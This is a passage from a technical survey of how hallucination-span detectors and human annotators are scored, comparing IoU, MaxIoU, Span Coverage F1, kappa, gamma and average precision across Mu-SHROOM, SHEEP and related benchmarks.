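MaxIoU = maxᵢ |P ∩ Hᵢ| / |P ∪ Hᵢ|.

A detector that marks characters 5–8 in the example has an IoU of 4/4 with A, 4/8 with B and 4/10 with C, so its MaxIoU is 1.00. The other detectors from the example compare as follows.

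| Detector marks | IoU with the hard label | MaxIoU | Closest annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | A |
| 5–12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B |
| 5–14 | 0.80 | 1.00 | C |
| 5–20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | C |
| 1–20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C |

Unlike ordinary IoU, MaxIoU gives a detector more credit for marking 5–8, a span one careful reader chose, than for marking 5–20, which no reader chose. It is therefore a reasonable way to avoid penalising a detector for choosing one defensible boundary over another.

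The drawback of MaxIoU is that a detector can score well by matching a single eccentric annotator. A detector that marked the whole statement about the founding of the Swedish navy, as one person in eleven apparently did, would have a MaxIoU of 1.00 despite its IoU of 0.11. Adding annotators can raise MaxIoU but never lower it, so an English answer with 12 annotators is easier to score well on than an answer in another language with three. If two empty annotations count as a perfect match, one inattentive annotator is enough to give full credit to a detector that marked nothing and missed every error.

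The UCSC team also tuned prompts for MaxIoU, but this had little effect. On the English test set, prompts tuned for IoU, Corr and MaxIoU had IoUs of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.60, all with a Corr of 0.55. Huang and colleagues suspect that the targets made little difference because the same LLM proposed the prompts each time. Their comparison of people and systems uses only IoU and Corr. Comparing them on MaxIoU would have tested how much of people's lower scores came from choosing boundaries that at least one official annotator had also chosen.

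### Holding out one annotator at a time

Mu-SHROOM's official annotators are a better standard for human performance, since they had the reference pages and followed the guidelines. But scoring them against the full hard label would be too generous, because each of them helped to create it. Leaving each annotator's marks out of the label used to score them avoids this problem.

This can make a large difference in a small panel. In the 20-character example, leaving out A leaves B and C, who agree on 5–12, so A's IoU stays at 0.50. Leaving out B leaves A and C, who agree only on 5–8, so B's IoU falls from 1.00 to 0.50. C's falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The average drops from 0.77 to 0.47 for the same set of marks.

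In *Mycelium* (October 2026), Belikova and Rykov applied this method to the English test set, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, about 11 per answer. They held out each annotator in turn and built two references from the rest, one with the characters that a strict majority had marked and one with every character that anyone had marked. The held-out annotators averaged an IoU of 0.561 against the majority and 0.462 against the union. The union of about ten people's marks includes the broadest version of every error and every stray mark, so most individuals cover much less of it.

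The average official annotator's IoU of 0.561 would have been near the top of the English ranking. At most four teams did better, since Liu and Chen came fifth with 0.54. The winner scored 0.65, so, as in the UCSC case, it was closer to the consensus than a typical annotator was. A system can achieve this by learning where people usually draw boundaries.

The figure also helps to explain the UCSC team's low scores. Its members averaged 0.43 on the validation set, 0.13 less than the official annotators on the test set. Huang and colleagues suggested that the missing reference texts and guidelines lowered the scores. This explanation is more likely than harder answers, because the team's systems did about equally well on both sets. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 0.55 on validation and 0.56 on test. The team's tuned GPT-4o scored about 0.05 higher than the official annotators.

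A newer model, GPT-5-mini, comes close to an official annotator without any tuning. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, gave it the same 154 answers with retrieved context and a single general prompt. Its average F1 was 0.642, against 0.653 for the held-out annotators. The comparison is approximate because Huang and Lane scored words and Belikova and Rykov scored characters. A similar F1 also doesn't mean that the model marks text as a person would. GPT-5-mini had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.55, so it marked nearly everything that the annotators had marked and much that they hadn't.

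People also agree less on answers with more marked text. The IoU against the majority fell to 0.455 when Belikova and Rykov pooled the characters of all answers instead of averaging separate scores. Pooling gives more weight to answers with many marks. An average person's score on short factual answers is probably too high a standard for detectors that check long texts.

### Nested marks and Span Coverage F1

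An IoU of 0.56 between human annotators could mean that they disagree about what is false, or only that they draw boundaries differently. Liu and Chen point out that in the answer about the Dutch swimmer, one annotator might mark only "silver" and another "a silver medal". These spans are 6 and 14 characters long, so the two annotators would have an IoU of 0.43 even though they agree about the mistake.

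Belikova and Rykov counted such cases among 6,280 pairs of annotators who had both marked something in an answer but whose marks differed. They found that 1,403 pairs (22.3 per cent) were nested, meaning that one person's marks lay inside the other's and both had the same number of separate spans. This is a conservative measure of boundary disagreement because it leaves out spans that overlap without either containing the other. It also leaves out a pair who marked "silver" and "a silver medal" if one of them also marked a second error. But the remaining pairs also include people who marked entirely different statements, so we can't tell from this count how much of the total disagreement is about boundaries.

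To avoid penalising narrower marks, Belikova and Rykov propose a score called Span Coverage F1. It treats whole spans as units and combines two proportions:

- coverage precision, the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside a reference span;
- coverage recall, the share of reference spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans.

Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A detector that marks "silver" gets 1 if the reference is "a silver medal", but one that marks "a silver medal" gets 0 if the reference is "silver", because its span extends beyond the reference.

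The table compares it with IoU, character-level F1 and exact-span F1, which gives credit only when both ends of a span match. The nested column covers 376 cases in which the held-out person's marks lay strictly inside the union of the others' marks and formed the same number of spans as that union. The last column is a stress test with an artificial detector that marks a single character in each reference span.

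| Score | Person v majority | Person v union | Nested cases | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the nested cases, every mark was inside text that other people had marked too, but the average IoU was only 0.503. A detector with an IoU of 0.50 may therefore mark the right place every time. A detector that marks half of the errors perfectly and misses the rest could get the same score, and would be much worse for a reader who relies on it.

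Span Coverage F1 separates these two detectors, but in the stress test, marking one character in each reference span scores a perfect 1.000 while recovering only 3.1 per cent of the reference text. A reader shown one highlighted letter in each false statement would know roughly where to look but not what was wrong. The score can also fall to 0 when a mark runs one character past the label. With a hard label of 5–12, marking character 6 alone scores 1, while marking 5–13 scores 0 despite an IoU of 0.89. Teams competing on Span Coverage F1 would have a reason to mark as little as possible, the opposite of the incentive under IoU. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with an overlap score such as IoU.

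Even when scored against the union of everyone else's marks, people averaged 0.750 rather than 1. Some marked text that no one else had, and some left out a passage that someone else considered wrong. Broader boundaries explain part of the shortfall, since people lose points for marking more text around an error than anyone else did. But people also lose points for skipping errors that others marked, and tolerating narrow boundaries won't remove that disagreement.

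Huang and Lane use a looser test, which counts a human span as found if the detector's marks overlap it at all. Across nine test sets drawn from six datasets, GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 7,542 of 10,066 human spans, or 74.9 per cent. They infer that many apparent errors are disagreements about boundaries. But where the model marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the human ones, enough to include a full sentence of correct text. The test is also easy to pass, since a detector that marked all the text would overlap every human span.

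Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed, and it attributed 64 per cent of them to faulty human labels. If this is right, about one human span in six was questionable. But the category includes duplicate marks and leftover fragments as well as true statements marked as false, and no person checked the sorting. Both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors, in which case GPT-5.4 would tend to classify real errors that GPT-5-mini had missed as faulty labels. Huang and Lane describe the proportions as approximate.

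### Rewriting answers instead of marking them

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement by changing what annotators do. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, they had people correct the 150 answers in the Chinese Mu-SHROOM test set instead of highlighting the errors. They reasoned that someone who has to write a correct sentence will read more carefully and see at once whether the correction works.

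Forty participants each corrected 15 answers in a word processor that recorded their changes. Half could check facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, and each answer went to two people from each group. Liu and colleagues asked them to fix factual errors while keeping the original structure and style as far as possible. They then treated all deleted text as marked and compared it with the text the original annotators had marked.

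They measured agreement as the share of pairs of annotators who made the same decision about a piece of text, averaged over the text of each answer. If four people all delete a word, or all keep it, the agreement is 1. A three-one split gives 0.50, because three of the six possible pairs agree, and a two-two split gives 0.33. Average agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for span marking. (Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues give 79.61 per cent for rewriting.)

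The figure for span marking is suspiciously low, because annotators who tossed a coin for every character would average 0.50 on this measure. One possible cause is that the soft labels in the Mu-SHROOM data describe spans that at least one person marked. If the calculation covered only those spans, it left out all the text that everyone considered correct, which would make agreement appear lower than it was.

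A second comparison, which doesn't depend on this calculation, counts how many tokens (characters or short pieces of text) per answer remain marked as the share of annotators required to mark them rises.

| Required share of annotators | Span marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

In the span-marking data, everyone marked only 15 per cent of the text that met the 50 per cent threshold, compared with 58 per cent in the rewriting data. Unanimity is harder with up to six annotators, as in the original Chinese data, than with four. If each person had an 80 per cent chance of marking a word, four people would all mark it 41 per cent of the time and six people 26 per cent. This explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

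Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting helps people find more hallucinations, but deleted text isn't always hallucinated. In one of their examples, an answer wrongly names *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and adds that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer belonged in an answer about a different film. Rewriting settles such cases because the corrected text has to make sense as a whole. It also increases the amount of deleted text, and people who delete long passages will agree on many characters at once.

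Huang and colleagues had tried a similar approach with an LLM, asking OpenAI's o1 to correct each answer with as few changes as possible. They counted as hallucinated any words it removed or replaced. o1's IoU on the English test set was 0.53, slightly below the 0.55 to 0.56 of GPT-4o-mini, which listed the unsupported text directly. But the reference labels were spans that people had marked, so the lower score doesn't show that o1's corrections were worse.

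The higher agreement in the Chinese experiment suggests that much of the original disagreement came from the marking task, not from different beliefs about the facts. All four rewriters deleted the nonsensical text in the list of a director's films, which the original annotators had marked inconsistently. Huang and colleagues had a similar impression of the English data, where people marked different spans even when they agreed on the facts.

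It's unclear how much of the improvement came from rewriting itself, because the rewriters were different people from the original annotators, there were fewer of them per answer, and they had Google or GPT-4o instead of Wikipedia. Better search tools could have increased agreement by helping more people find the same facts. The rewriters still didn't fully agree on facts. In the same answer, one missed a film wrongly credited to the director. They also disagreed about whether an unusual spelling of the director's name was an error, which depends on how hallucination is defined. Participants without a computer science background deleted about a quarter more text than the others, perhaps because many had studied the humanities and knew more about the history and art in the questions.

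To separate these causes, a study would have to randomly assign annotators from the same pool to marking or rewriting, and give both groups the same search tool. It would also help to record whether two people agree that an answer contains an error before comparing their spans, as *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) does for texts about images.

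## LLMs and human annotators marking the same errors: other measures of agreement

Two annotators can disagree about whether a text contains an error, where it is, how far it extends and what kind of error it is. IoU combines the first three in one number and leaves out the fourth. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares six LLMs with human annotators on three tasks, using several measures that partly separate these types of disagreement.

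| Task | Texts | Human annotators | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in generated reports | 1,200 | Crowdworkers | 6 |
| Errors in translations from English | 2,854 | Professional translators | 2 |
| Propaganda techniques in news articles | 100 | Experts | 18 |

Annotating the reports is the task closest to hallucination detection. Four LLMs wrote these weather forecasts, product descriptions and football match reports from structured data, and the errors include statements that contradict the data or cannot be checked against it. Kasner and colleagues chose 50 crowdworkers from 230 who had taken a qualification test. Each LLM annotator received the guidelines written for people and returned a list of quoted spans, each with a category and a one-sentence reason.

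The scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. In a trial on 84 reports, removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt raised the number of spans Llama 3.3 marked per report from 2.4 to 3.4 and lowered its F1 from 0.16 to 0.09. Asking it to reason step by step lowered F1 to 0.08, because the reasoning led it to leave some errors unmarked, and it marked only 0.8 spans per report.

### Why Cohen's kappa does not fit free spans

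Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct the agreement between two annotators for chance. If Pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and Pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

If two people each answer yes to half of a set of yes-or-no questions and agree on 80 per cent of them, their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

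The formula needs a fixed list of items that both annotators label. Annotators who mark free spans have no such list, because each decides where a span starts and ends. Nobody can count the spans that both considered and left unmarked, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, has no clear value.

Kappa can be calculated by treating every character as an item, but the result then depends on the amount of correct text. In the 20-character example with a hard label of 5–12, a detector that marks 5–8 agrees with the label on 16 characters. Chance agreement is 0.56, so kappa is 0.55. If the output had another 80 characters of correct text that neither marked, kappa would be 0.65 for the same marks. With still more correct text, kappa approaches the F1 of 0.67.

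Kappa calculated over characters would also count one judgement many times, for example 40 times when an annotator marks a 40-character sentence. And a character inside two overlapping spans of different categories has no single label to compare.

### Counts, overlap and gamma

Kasner and colleagues' simplest measure is the Pearson correlation, across texts, between the number of spans the LLM marked and the number the human annotators marked. It shows whether an LLM finds more errors in the texts where people find more. An LLM that always marked as many spans as a person, but never the same ones, would still score a perfect 1.

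Their second measure is an F1 that gives partial credit for overlap. For each span the LLM marked, they find the human span that covers the most of it and record the share covered. Precision is the average of these shares. Recall is calculated the same way, starting from the human spans, and F1 combines the two as usual.

The overlap-weighted F1 gives every span equal weight, whatever its length. If a person marks a wrong one-digit drug dose and a wrong street name of twenty letters, and a detector finds only the street name, the character-level F1 is 0.98 but the overlap-weighted F1 is 0.67, because the detector found one of the two errors. The measure also penalises fragments. If a person marks characters 5–12 as one span and a detector marks them as eight one-character spans, the IoU is 1.00, but each fragment covers only an eighth of the human span, so recall is 0.13 and F1 is 0.22. The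 system that came second in Chinese at Mu-SHROOM, with about 138 fragments per answer, would probably have done much worse on this measure.

Kasner and colleagues calculate both a "soft" F1, which counts all overlaps, and a "hard" F1, which counts only overlaps between spans of the same category. These names are unrelated to soft and hard labels. A large difference between the two scores means that annotators often marked overlapping spans but assigned them different error categories.

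F1 gives no credit for adjacent marks that don't overlap, and it doesn't correct for chance agreement. Gamma, a measure from computational linguistics, addresses both problems. In *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma for Inter-annotator Agreement Measure and Alignment*, Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015) argued that when annotators choose their own span boundaries, comparing their spans requires matching them up first, and that this alignment should follow the same principles as the agreement score.

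The algorithm tries to pair each span from one annotator with a span from the other. A pair costs more the further apart its boundaries are, and more again if the categories differ. A span without a partner has a fixed cost. The algorithm chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost, which is the observed dissimilarity. It then estimates the dissimilarity to expect by chance by sampling from all the annotations, and

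γ = 1 − observed dissimilarity / expected dissimilarity.

Identical annotations have a gamma of 1, and random ones average about 0. If the observed dissimilarity is 0.6 and the dissimilarity expected by chance is 0.8, gamma is 0.25. Negative values mean the annotators agree less than expected by chance.

Gamma is undefined when one side marked nothing, and F1 does not account for texts without any marks. Kasner and colleagues score these texts separately as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of spans that the other side marked. The score is 1 if neither side marked anything, 0.50 for one span and 0.25 for three. This is milder than the Mu-SHROOM rule, where a single mark on an answer with an empty hard label lowers the score from 1 to 0. The score ignores span length, so an LLM that marks an entire correct text as one span gets 0.50, while one that marks three single words gets 0.25. An LLM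 that never marks anything also gets 0.50 on every text in which a person found one error, so the score is of little use without the other measures.

Agreement between LLMs and people was moderate overall. On the generated reports, the strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. This human baseline may be imprecise because the crowdworkers' control set had only 12 reports. On propaganda, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest gamma, 0.20 (the main text of the paper gives 0.16), which is about a fifth of the way from random to identical marks. The propaganda task is difficult partly because the articles average more than 900 words and annotators had 18 categories to choose from.

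GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were among the models that generated the reports and also among the judges. Researchers could therefore use the released annotations to look for self-preference, if they accepted the crowdworkers' marks as the standard.

### Checking the marks by hand

Kasner and colleagues reviewed a sample of the marks to see how far that trust is justified. They judged 49.5 per cent of 216 LLM marks and 45.3 per cent of 108 human marks to be completely correct. The four-point gap is less than one standard error in samples this small, so the review found no clear difference between LLMs and people. Among the LLMs, the figure for the three reasoning models was 56.5 per cent, which puts the other three at about 43 per cent if all six contributed equally to the sample.

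The LLM marks that passed the review overlapped with human marks by only 24 per cent, or 51 per cent if category is ignored. The human annotations were therefore missing about half of what the LLMs had correctly marked, and all of that half counts as LLM error in an agreement score.

The effect on precision is large. If half of an LLM's marks are correct and the human marks cover half of those, the correct marks contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to its precision. Unless some of its wrong marks also coincide with human ones, its apparent error rate will be 75%, although its true error rate is 50%. If the categories also have to match, the contribution falls to about 0.12 and the apparent error rate rises to nearly 90%.

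Human annotators who miss errors can also have a low IoU with each other, even when everything they mark is an error. Suppose a text contains ten equally long errors and two people each find five of them, independently and with perfect boundaries. They will have 2.5 errors in common on average, and their IoU will be about a third.

Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a judge is wrong. The judge may still be wrong, since Kasner and colleagues rejected half of the LLM marks they checked. In their review, as in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, plausible reasons from the LLMs may have persuaded reviewers to accept some doubtful marks. But Kasner and colleagues required marks to be completely correct, so some of those they rejected may have been partly right.

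### Translation errors in 2026

The crowdworker result has not held for translation. Kasner and colleagues found that professional translators agreed better with each other than with the LLMs. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao came to the same conclusion in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026). They tested four newer models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) on two public datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition, and on a private set of translated web pages.

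They calculated two kinds of F1. Span overlap counts two spans as a match if they share any character, as in Huang and Lane's test, while character overlap depends on how many characters the matched spans share.

| Dataset | Measure | Two people | LLM and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT25 | Span overlap | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| WMT25 | Character overlap | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| WMT23 | Span overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
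| WMT23 | Character overlap | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Web pages | Span overlap | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Web pages | Character overlap | 0.28 | 0.16–0.25 |

Differences in span boundaries cannot explain the whole gap, because the LLMs were still about 0.14 behind on span overlap on WMT25. They were particularly weak on minor errors. On the web pages, Gemini agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other on major errors (0.24 against 0.20), but much less on minor ones (0.19 against 0.27).

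Some of the gap may come from the set-up. At least 80 per cent of the character positions the LLMs gave did not match the text they quoted. Almaghout and colleagues corrected this by searching for the quoted text and using its first occurrence, so a mark on a repeated word could end up in the wrong place. They also turned off reasoning in DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low in GPT-OSS, although reasoning models had done better in the manual review by Kasner and colleagues.

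In one language pair, the LLMs were clearly wrong. About 60 per cent of the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The guidelines required marking such translations in full and scoring them zero. The human annotators did so consistently, while the LLMs gave high scores to translations that were accurate but in the wrong variety of Arabic. This increases the average gap in the table, but by at most 0.07 if all 14 language pairs count equally.

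Elsewhere, the human labels were more likely to be the problem. Two rounds of human quality scores for web pages translated from English into Hindi and Thai showed almost no agreement, or even negative agreement. Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, and Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round was faulty. An LLM judge can therefore agree with human scores better than the human scores agree with each other, simply because human agreement is so low.

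### High correlation with different scores

For overall quality scores, Almaghout and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works with numerical scores and more than two annotators. They preferred it to correlation because it corrects for chance and compares the actual scores.

Pearson correlation and kappa can differ when a judge consistently scores too high. Suppose people give four answers 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the judge gives them 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The Pearson correlation is 1, but the judge and the people don't agree on a single score. Observed agreement is therefore 0 and chance agreement is 0.25, so kappa is (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = −0.33.

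*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges for this problem. The judges scored how well each of 1,994 answers matched a reference answer, but did not mark spans. Three experts scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average kappa between two experts was 0.801. To pass, a judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average score, and then a kappa with the experts no more than one standard deviation below the typical human value.

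Thirty-six judges passed the correlation test, but only 27 of them also passed the kappa test. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728. Nemotron-mini-4B and Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same correlation (0.671 and 0.670), but their kappas were 0.615 and 0.532.

Han and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. None of the real judges had a gap close to that size. The number that failed also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of the conventional 1.96 standard deviations instead of one, 33 of the 36 would have passed. Judges with a high correlation therefore usually had a high kappa too, but the correlation alone could not have identified the exceptions.

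Correlation is a seriously limited measure of leniency. If a judge adds the same amount to the score of every answer it wrote, its correlation with human scores on those answers doesn't change. Mixtral-8x22B, the judge with the highest kappa (0.813), generated some of the answers in the dataset. The published scores combine all generators, so they don't show whether it scored its own answers more leniently.

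### Average precision and matching whole spans

Two further measures address two weaknesses of IoU in span marking: it depends on a cutoff, and it ignores how characters are grouped.

Rykov and colleagues avoid the cutoff in PsiloQA by also reporting average precision (AP). This score ranks the characters from most to least suspect according to the detector and moves down the list. At each step n it multiplies the precision so far, p(n), by the increase in recall, Δr(n), and adds up the results:

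AP = Σ p(n) · Δr(n).

The detector in the 20-character example whose probabilities never exceed 0.09 has an IoU of 0 but an AP of 1.00, because it ranks all eight labelled characters above the rest. AP thus shows whether another cutoff might improve a poor IoU. Unlike Corr, AP uses yes-or-no labels, so a detector doesn't need to reproduce the degree of disagreement among annotators. But AP isn't corrected for chance, so a detector that gives every character the same probability gets an AP equal to the share of the text that is labelled.

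FActScore's results on the Finnish part of PsiloQA show why the cutoff matters. The method splits an answer into separate claims, and here it used GPT-4o to check each one. Its AP was 0.74, close to the best classifier's 0.76, but its IoU was 0.28 against 0.68. The cutoff seems a likelier cause of the low IoU than imprecise boundaries, the explanation Rykov and colleagues give, because imprecise boundaries should have lowered AP as well. They fixed the cutoff at 0.5 for FActScore but tuned it for each language for the methods based on the generator's uncertainty.

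The choice of score also affected how GPT-4o compared with human annotators. On 100 English answers, pairs of annotators averaged an AP of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.77. GPT-4o's marks, compared with the combined marks of three annotators, had a higher AP (0.84) but a lower IoU (0.71). The higher AP doesn't show that GPT-4o agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, because three people's combined marks form a more finely graded ranking than one person's.

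*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) handles grouping by treating each hallucination as one unit. Its dataset contains answers that LLMs give after using tools such as a search engine or a calculator. The scoring program pairs the detector's spans with the labelled ones and counts a pair as correct only if its IoU exceeds 0.75. Every remaining span counts as a false alarm or a miss, and F1 is calculated from these counts.

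Applied to the hard label of 5–12, the measures give very different results.

| Detector marks | IoU | Character kappa | Overlap-weighted F1 | AP | F1 with matching at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5–12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5–12 as eight spans | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5–14 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1–20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0 |

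Matching at an IoU threshold of 0.75 gives full credit to a mark with a small boundary error and none to a mark with a larger one. It is much stricter than Span Coverage F1 towards narrow marks. "Lyon" and "in Lyon" have an IoU of 0.57, so a detector that marked one when the label was the other would get both a false alarm and a miss. Many of the official Mu-SHROOM annotators' marks would also fail to match, since their average IoU in English was only 0.56.

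The threshold is more reasonable for ToolHACE because most of its errors are artificial. Ivanov and colleagues created them by altering a correct answer or the tool output it was based on, so they knew where each error began and ended. LLM judges labelled the naturally occurring errors and checked the test set. Ten people then reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 90 to 97 per cent of the labels, depending on the type of error.

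Scoring whole spans changes the ranking of detectors. ModernBERT-base, a small classifier trained on ToolHACE, had an average F1 of 0.95 at classifying responses as correct or by type of error, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o given no examples. On span matching, both scored 0.66. However, the span scores cover only hallucinated responses whose error type the model identified correctly, so false alarms on correct responses don't lower them.

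## The 2026 SHROOM-Visions task: how scoring rules change the result

SHROOM-Visions kept the names of the two Mu-SHROOM scores, IoU and Corr, but changed the scoring rules. Detectors now had to find errors in answers about images. Twenty-seven teams made 623 submissions, and the best English IoU was 0.49, compared with 0.65 in 2025. The new material may be harder, but the new rules would have changed the scores even with the same texts and detectors.

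### The SHEEP data

The task used SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images, divided equally between English, French, Italian and Chinese. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* explains that the images and questions come from two older collections that are meant to be difficult. HaloQuest includes questions that assume something false about the image. VISaGE contains images of things with unusual features, such as a three-legged cat, and questions about those features.

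The answers come from three sources.

| Source | Answers per language | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,300 | Random sample of the outputs of five models |
| Preselected | 2,300 | Outputs of the same models, chosen with the help of a judge |
| Human-written | 400 | Answers in which people deliberately included errors |

The five generators were Gemma 3, InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. Random sampling shows how often each kind of error occurs but yields few examples of the rarer kinds. The SHEEP team therefore used Gemma 3, one of the generators, to check all the outputs for errors. They kept every answer in which it reported a counting error or misread text, and filled the rest of the sample with a more balanced mix of the common error types.

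The human-written answers are meant to keep the benchmark useful after the five generators are out of date. For each language, fluent speakers wrote 100 answers, each with one type of error. The team machine-translated these into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand. All the human-written answers are in the test set, where they make up about a third of the items, so detectors had none to train on.

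Three annotators checked each answer against the image. They marked the false or unsupported spans and assigned each to one of five types: invention, mischaracterisation of something visible, misread text, miscounting or other. A claim that the image couldn't confirm counted as a hallucination even if it was true, but expressions of doubt such as "it looks like" did not.

The SHEEP team measured annotators' agreement on whether an answer contained any error, the type of error and which characters were wrong. For the first, they used a version of Krippendorff's alpha that assumes guesses would split evenly between yes and no. It equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of annotator pairs that disagree, so 20 per cent disagreement gives 0.60. For the characters, they averaged the IoU over all pairs of annotators.

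Annotators agreed most on the human-written answers and least on the random ones, with the preselected ones in between. This is probably partly because the human-written errors had clearer boundaries. Annotators often marked exactly one span in these answers, whereas a model that accepts a false premise may describe the imaginary object for several sentences. High agreement makes the human-written answers a cleaner test, though not a more representative sample of what models write.

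### The three scores and the best results

For every character, a detector had to give a probability of hallucination and, where it marked something, an error type. Vázquez and colleagues ranked teams separately in each language on three scores. IoU and Corr ignored the error types. The third score, Corr by error type, required detectors to get them right. (In July, Mickus (2026), in *Second Call for Participation*, had told entrants to expect two scores, one with error types and one without.)

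To calculate Corr by error type for an answer, the scoring program takes each type that either the annotators or the detector used. It calculates a separate correlation for the characters marked with that type, then averages:

Corr by type = (1/|L|) Σ ρ(rₗ, r̂ₗ),

where L is the set of types used by either side, and rₗ and r̂ₗ are the annotators' and the detector's values for type l. Suppose the annotators marked one counting error. A detector that marks the same characters with the same probabilities and calls them a counting error gets 1. If it also reports misread text elsewhere, it gets the average of 1 and 0, or 0.50. If it finds the right characters but calls them an invention, it gets 0, because neither type has marks from both sides.

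Kulakov and colleagues measured how much of the score depends on the types. When their system gave every span the most common type, its average score over the four languages was 0.248. A trained type classifier raised this to 0.336, while ordinary Corr hardly changed (from 0.463 to 0.467).

The table below shows the best results for each language. The last column gives the score of a baseline that marks nothing, and this score is the same on all three measures.

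| Language | Corr | Corr by type | IoU | Marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Vázquez and colleagues report best averages of 0.58 for Corr, 0.46 for Corr by type and 0.51 for IoU. No single team achieved all three, since the Corr and IoU figures average the best score in each language, whichever team it came from. TÜRKSAT led in English and had the best Italian IoU, while Vroom-Vroom had the other best scores. Vroom-Vroom averaged 0.57 for Corr, 0.46 for Corr by type and 0.49 for IoU, and TÜRKSAT averaged 0.56, 0.45 and 0.50.

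The overview contains some small inconsistencies. TÜRKSAT's English IoU is 0.48 in the text, 0.486 on the leaderboard and 0.487 in the breakdown by source. The leaderboard figure is an average over resampled test sets, while the breakdown figure comes directly from the team's best submission. Both round to 0.49, so the text seems to have dropped the last digit. The text also reports that no system exceeded 0.6 on any score, but Vroom-Vroom's Chinese Corr was 0.608.

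### When one annotator is enough

In 2025, a character counted as hallucinated only if more than half of the annotators marked it, but in 2026 one annotator's mark was enough. As the table shows, this change extends the hard label in the 20-character example from characters 5–12 to 5–14.

| Detector marks | IoU, 2025 rule | IoU, 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5–12 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
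| 5–14 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5–20 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1–20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The new rule lowers the scores of narrow marks and raises those of broad ones. A detector that marks 5–8 used to score the same as one that marks 5–20, but the second, which marks too much, now scores clearly higher.

The same thing happens with a real answer from SHEEP. A French question asks what the black sheep is doing, and the model replies in two sentences that it is grazing. All three annotators marked this as invented, but one marked four short phrases, another two longer stretches and the third the entire answer. Their IoUs would be 0.71, 0.87 and 0.76 against the 2025 label, but they are 0.54, 0.66 and 1.00 against the 2026 label, which is the whole answer. The third annotator, who did not separate the false phrases from the rest, moves from second place to first.

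Such differences matter a lot in SHEEP because only one annotator marked 80 to 86 per cent of the hallucinated characters, depending on the language, as Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) report in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*. The 2025 rule would therefore have kept only 14 to 20 per cent of the characters that counted as hallucinated in 2026. A detector that marked exactly the text on which at least two annotators agreed would miss the rest. Its average IoU could still be higher than 0.20, because the official score gives every answer equal weight and, as Ehsan and colleagues found, the worst tenth of answers contain more than half of the marked characters.

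Ehsan and colleagues found that some annotators marked only a wrong attribute, while others also marked the correct description that followed it. Annotators also disagreed about facts that are true but hard to confirm from the image, such as where a photograph was taken when it shows no place name. Under the 2026 rule, the broadest interpretation determines the label in both cases.

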